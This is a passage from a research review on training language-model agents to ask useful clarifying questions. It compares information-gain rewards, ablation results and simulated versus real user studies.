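Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_t \setminus u_t$ is the same conversation with that reply blanked out. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability assigned by the frozen copy. The method clips the result to between −0.5 and 2, then multiplies it by 0.3.

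Suppose Dana wants a table at eight. Without her reply, the frozen copy gives eight o'clock a probability of 0.4. The agent asks "Seven or eight?", she answers, and the probability rises to 0.96. The gain is log(0.96/0.4), or about 0.88, so the question earns 0.26. If the agent asks whether the dinner is for a birthday, her reply leaves the probability at 0.4 and the question earns nothing. The measure depends on the probability of the correct answer, so it doesn't reward questions about irrelevant facts.

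A model that never asks can't earn this credit, so a signed bonus at the end of the conversation depends on whether it asked at all:

| | Agent asks | Agent doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

If a correct booking earns 1 and a wrong one 0, Dana's ambiguous request could lead to these totals:

| What the agent does | Booking | Credit for the question | Bonus | Total |
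|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Seven or eight?", books eight | 1 | 0.26 | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| Guesses eight | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Asks about a birthday, books seven | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Guesses seven | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

These totals are simplified, because the actual method rescales the credit for questions and the final rewards separately before combining them. They still show that a lucky guess scores lower than a good question, which would not be true if only the booking counted. They also show that the agent gets the bonus for any question about an ambiguous query, even a pointless one.

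Li, Wu and Meng tested what each part contributes by leaving it out. The scores are again for overlap with the correct answer.

| Version of CIGAsk | Score, all queries | Score, queries where it asked | Asked if ambiguous | Asked if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without the bonus | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without credit for questions | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
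| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the model's questions, and the credit for questions improves its answers when it does ask. These effects are less separate than the paper suggests, since the credit also led the model to ask more about clear queries. Each version was trained only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

The bonus also requires someone to label every training query as ambiguous or clear, since ordinary requests don't come with such labels.

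### Choosing what to ask

A request may leave out several details, some more important than others. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) worked out which omissions hurt a coding agent most. They divided the information in bug reports into six kinds, had GPT-5 rewrite the reports leaving out some kinds, and ran an agent on 700 of the rewritten reports. It fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% with the full reports.

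They then calculated a Shapley value for each of the six kinds of information. This is the average change in the predicted result when that kind is added, taken over every possible order of adding the six. The table shows these values, rescaled to add up to 1, and how two models divided their questions.

| Kind of information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
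| How to make the fix | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software version and settings | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| How to reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside documents | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that what people most often leave out is not what matters most, but their table and text contradict each other. The table has error information missing from 65% of a sample of poor reports and expected behaviour missing from 33%, while the text reverses the figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is what the agent needs most.

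A question about something important is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Most users can share a stack trace, the program's record of where it crashed, but few could say in what order the program's internal components run. Asking more questions didn't reliably raise the success rate, and the share of answerable questions fell as the number grew.

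CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, learned from these findings. It asks all its questions before a separate agent starts on the code. Its reward has four equal parts:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

The first three parts are the share of questions that ask for something the report doesn't already contain, the share that differ from the model's other questions, and the share that the user can answer. The fourth is the average weight of the information the questions seek.

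In a test on 250 faults, the agent fixed 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's. It fixed 41.6% when it had the full reports. The agent fixed only three more faults with CLARITI's questions than with GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per fault compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Only about 37% of each model's questions were answerable.

Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's instructions. That can't fully explain the drop, because the share of questions that were answerable fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 Nano had a 29.6% success rate with about the same share.

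The order of questions also matters when asking about preferences. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) start from a complete profile of a person's taste in films. A large model arranges the facts from general to specific and writes a question about each. The researchers then delete the facts one at a time, most specific first, and train a smaller model to use the remaining facts to produce the question that would recover the one just deleted. In use, the smaller model starts from an empty profile, so it asks about genres and decades first and about directors and humour later.

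Training raised the word overlap between the reconstructed profile and the true one from 0.40 to 0.68 on one measure. But the model keeps asking questions until it has rebuilt the profile or reached a limit of ten, so it doesn't learn to decide whether a question is worth asking. All its users were simulated.

### Asking too much

Training a model to ask can make it ask too much. Andukuri and colleagues found that a model trained only on good questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking, so they also train it on final replies. When Sun and colleagues left out the penalties for user effort, their agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or would have had to research.

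CIGAsk penalizes needless questions but still produces many. Roughly six in ten of the queries its main model asked about were already clear, because clear queries far outnumber ambiguous ones in its main dataset. But with the same method, a different model, Gemma-2-9B, asked about 81.3% of the ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of the clear ones.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, give the model a reason to stay silent without labelling queries as ambiguous or clear. They train a small clarifier that watches another agent handle customer requests. After each step the agent takes in the company's software, the clarifier can put a question to the customer. Its reward is

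$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right]$$

Here $G$ is a written description of the customer's true goal, $L$ is its length in tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), $x$ is the record so far, and $Q$ and $A$ are the question and answer. The clarifier scores zero if it stays silent, and less than zero if it asks a question and the exchange makes the true goal harder to predict.

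Training reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while the agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. The agent succeeded 15.4% of the time with no clarifier and 18.0% when it was given the customer's full goal, so even perfect questions could have raised its success rate only slightly further. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one.

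Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a judge model rated highly. The clarifier then asked 2.9 questions per task, and success fell to 13.2%. This agrees with Zhang, Knox and Choi's findings about ratings of single replies.

The two information-gain methods differ in whether a frozen copy or the model being trained measures the value of replies. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy, and its score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 when it used the model being trained instead. Deng and colleagues use the model being trained and report steady improvement. A frozen copy may therefore be necessary for some set-ups but not for others.

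Asking generic questions is a separate problem from asking too many. Before its reward training, CLARITI tended to ask for the software version or a reproducible example regardless of what the bug report said. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore penalize questions that resemble the ones CLARITI asks about other bugs. But some questions are common because they are useful, and a user who left out the software version won't mind that the model asks everyone for it.

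### Simulated users and real ones

If a simulated user reveals everything in reply to any question, a model can earn its reward by asking anything. Deng and colleagues prevent this with a simulated user that gives details only when the question is specific and relevant. An unreliable simulated user can also harm training. When Li, Wu and Meng replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller model's replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The model trained with it asked for clarification on 46% of ambiguous queries, compared with 87% for the model trained with GPT-4o. A more capable simulator with 7 billion parameters worked almost as well as GPT-4o.

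Models can also adapt to the particular user they train with. Andukuri and colleagues reported a 72% win rate, which fell to 65% and 62% with two other simulated users. Montazeralghaem and colleagues trained their questioner and their simulated user on the same set of generated questions, which probably made the two unusually well matched.

Qian and colleagues found that real people were more forthcoming than simulated users in two guessing games. GPT-4o, playing the user, mostly replied "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and offered hints. The smaller model that Qian and colleagues trained guessed what people were thinking of in 32 of 41 games, compared with 25 when GPT-4o played the user. The untrained models didn't play with people, so this result shows that people were helpful but not that training helped.

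The results for coding were less encouraging. Sun and colleagues had 33 programmers work through 100 tasks with each of three agents. The programmers gave the PPP agent an average overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. But it resolved only 71% of the problems, compared with 70% before training and 85% for GPT-5. Some participants complained about excessive or generic questions, and about an agent that repeated itself when they didn't have the details it asked for.

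The simulated user's ratings of how much effort questions take also didn't match people's. In training, the agent asked almost no questions that the simulator classed as high-effort, yet people reported more high-effort questions from this agent than from the other two. These people could even see the full problem description and the correct fix, which most users of a coding agent can't.

The document-writing study by Wu and colleagues is better evidence that training can help real people. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the unchanged one, and people finished 10.4% sooner, though some said it asked for things they had already told it. Participants had to continue for at least eight turns, so the study can't show whether they would have kept answering questions if they had been free to stop. Both studies also paid their participants.

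### New tasks and hidden beliefs

Training a model to ask for clarification carries over to new tasks to some extent. Wu and colleagues trained a model on coding conversations and tested it on questions about short passages. The habit of asking transferred better than the judgement of when to ask. The model asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

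Sun and colleagues trained their agent to locate functions and then had it repair whole programs. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% when the requests were vague, but fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%, when they were precise. The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained on retail customers raised the average success rate on airline tasks from 24.5% to 29.9%. There were only 50 airline tasks, so this is fewer than three extra successes per agent.

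The averages in *UserRL* mostly reflect the kinds of task the models were trained on. The smaller model's score in travel planning, one of those tasks, rose from 0.14 to 0.51. It gained much less on the three kinds it was not trained on. It won five more of the 41 guessing games and answered one more of 125 search questions correctly, and its score for finding out what a user intended rose from 1.74 to 1.81.

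For CIGAsk, Li, Wu and Meng retrained models on each of the other clarification datasets, so those results show that the method transfers but not that the learned behaviour does. Without retraining, they also tested one model on two sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on about 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, and answered about as accurately as before. This suggests it hadn't learned to ask all the time, but the researchers didn't measure how often its clarifying questions were needed.

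None of these eight studies measures whether an agent asks what somebody believes. The hidden information is mostly task details, such as a year or an error message, and preferences, such as favourite film genres. Two environments in *UserRL* come closest. In one, a guessing game, the agent asks about something the user has in mind, but it isn't a belief that could be true or false. In the other, the agent tries to change the user's opinion and is scored only on how far the opinion moves, so a better score doesn't show that the agent first found out why the user disagreed.

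Rewards like CIGAsk's might discourage questions about beliefs. Suppose Dana would like a table at eight but wrongly believes that the kitchen closes then. The agent asks what time would suit her, and she replies that it can't be eight because the kitchen will be closed. Her reply lowers the probability that the frozen copy assigns to eight o'clock, the correct answer, so the question loses credit even though it revealed the mistake the agent needs to correct. CIGAsk's training never includes such a case, because its simulated users always know what they mean and have no false beliefs about the task.
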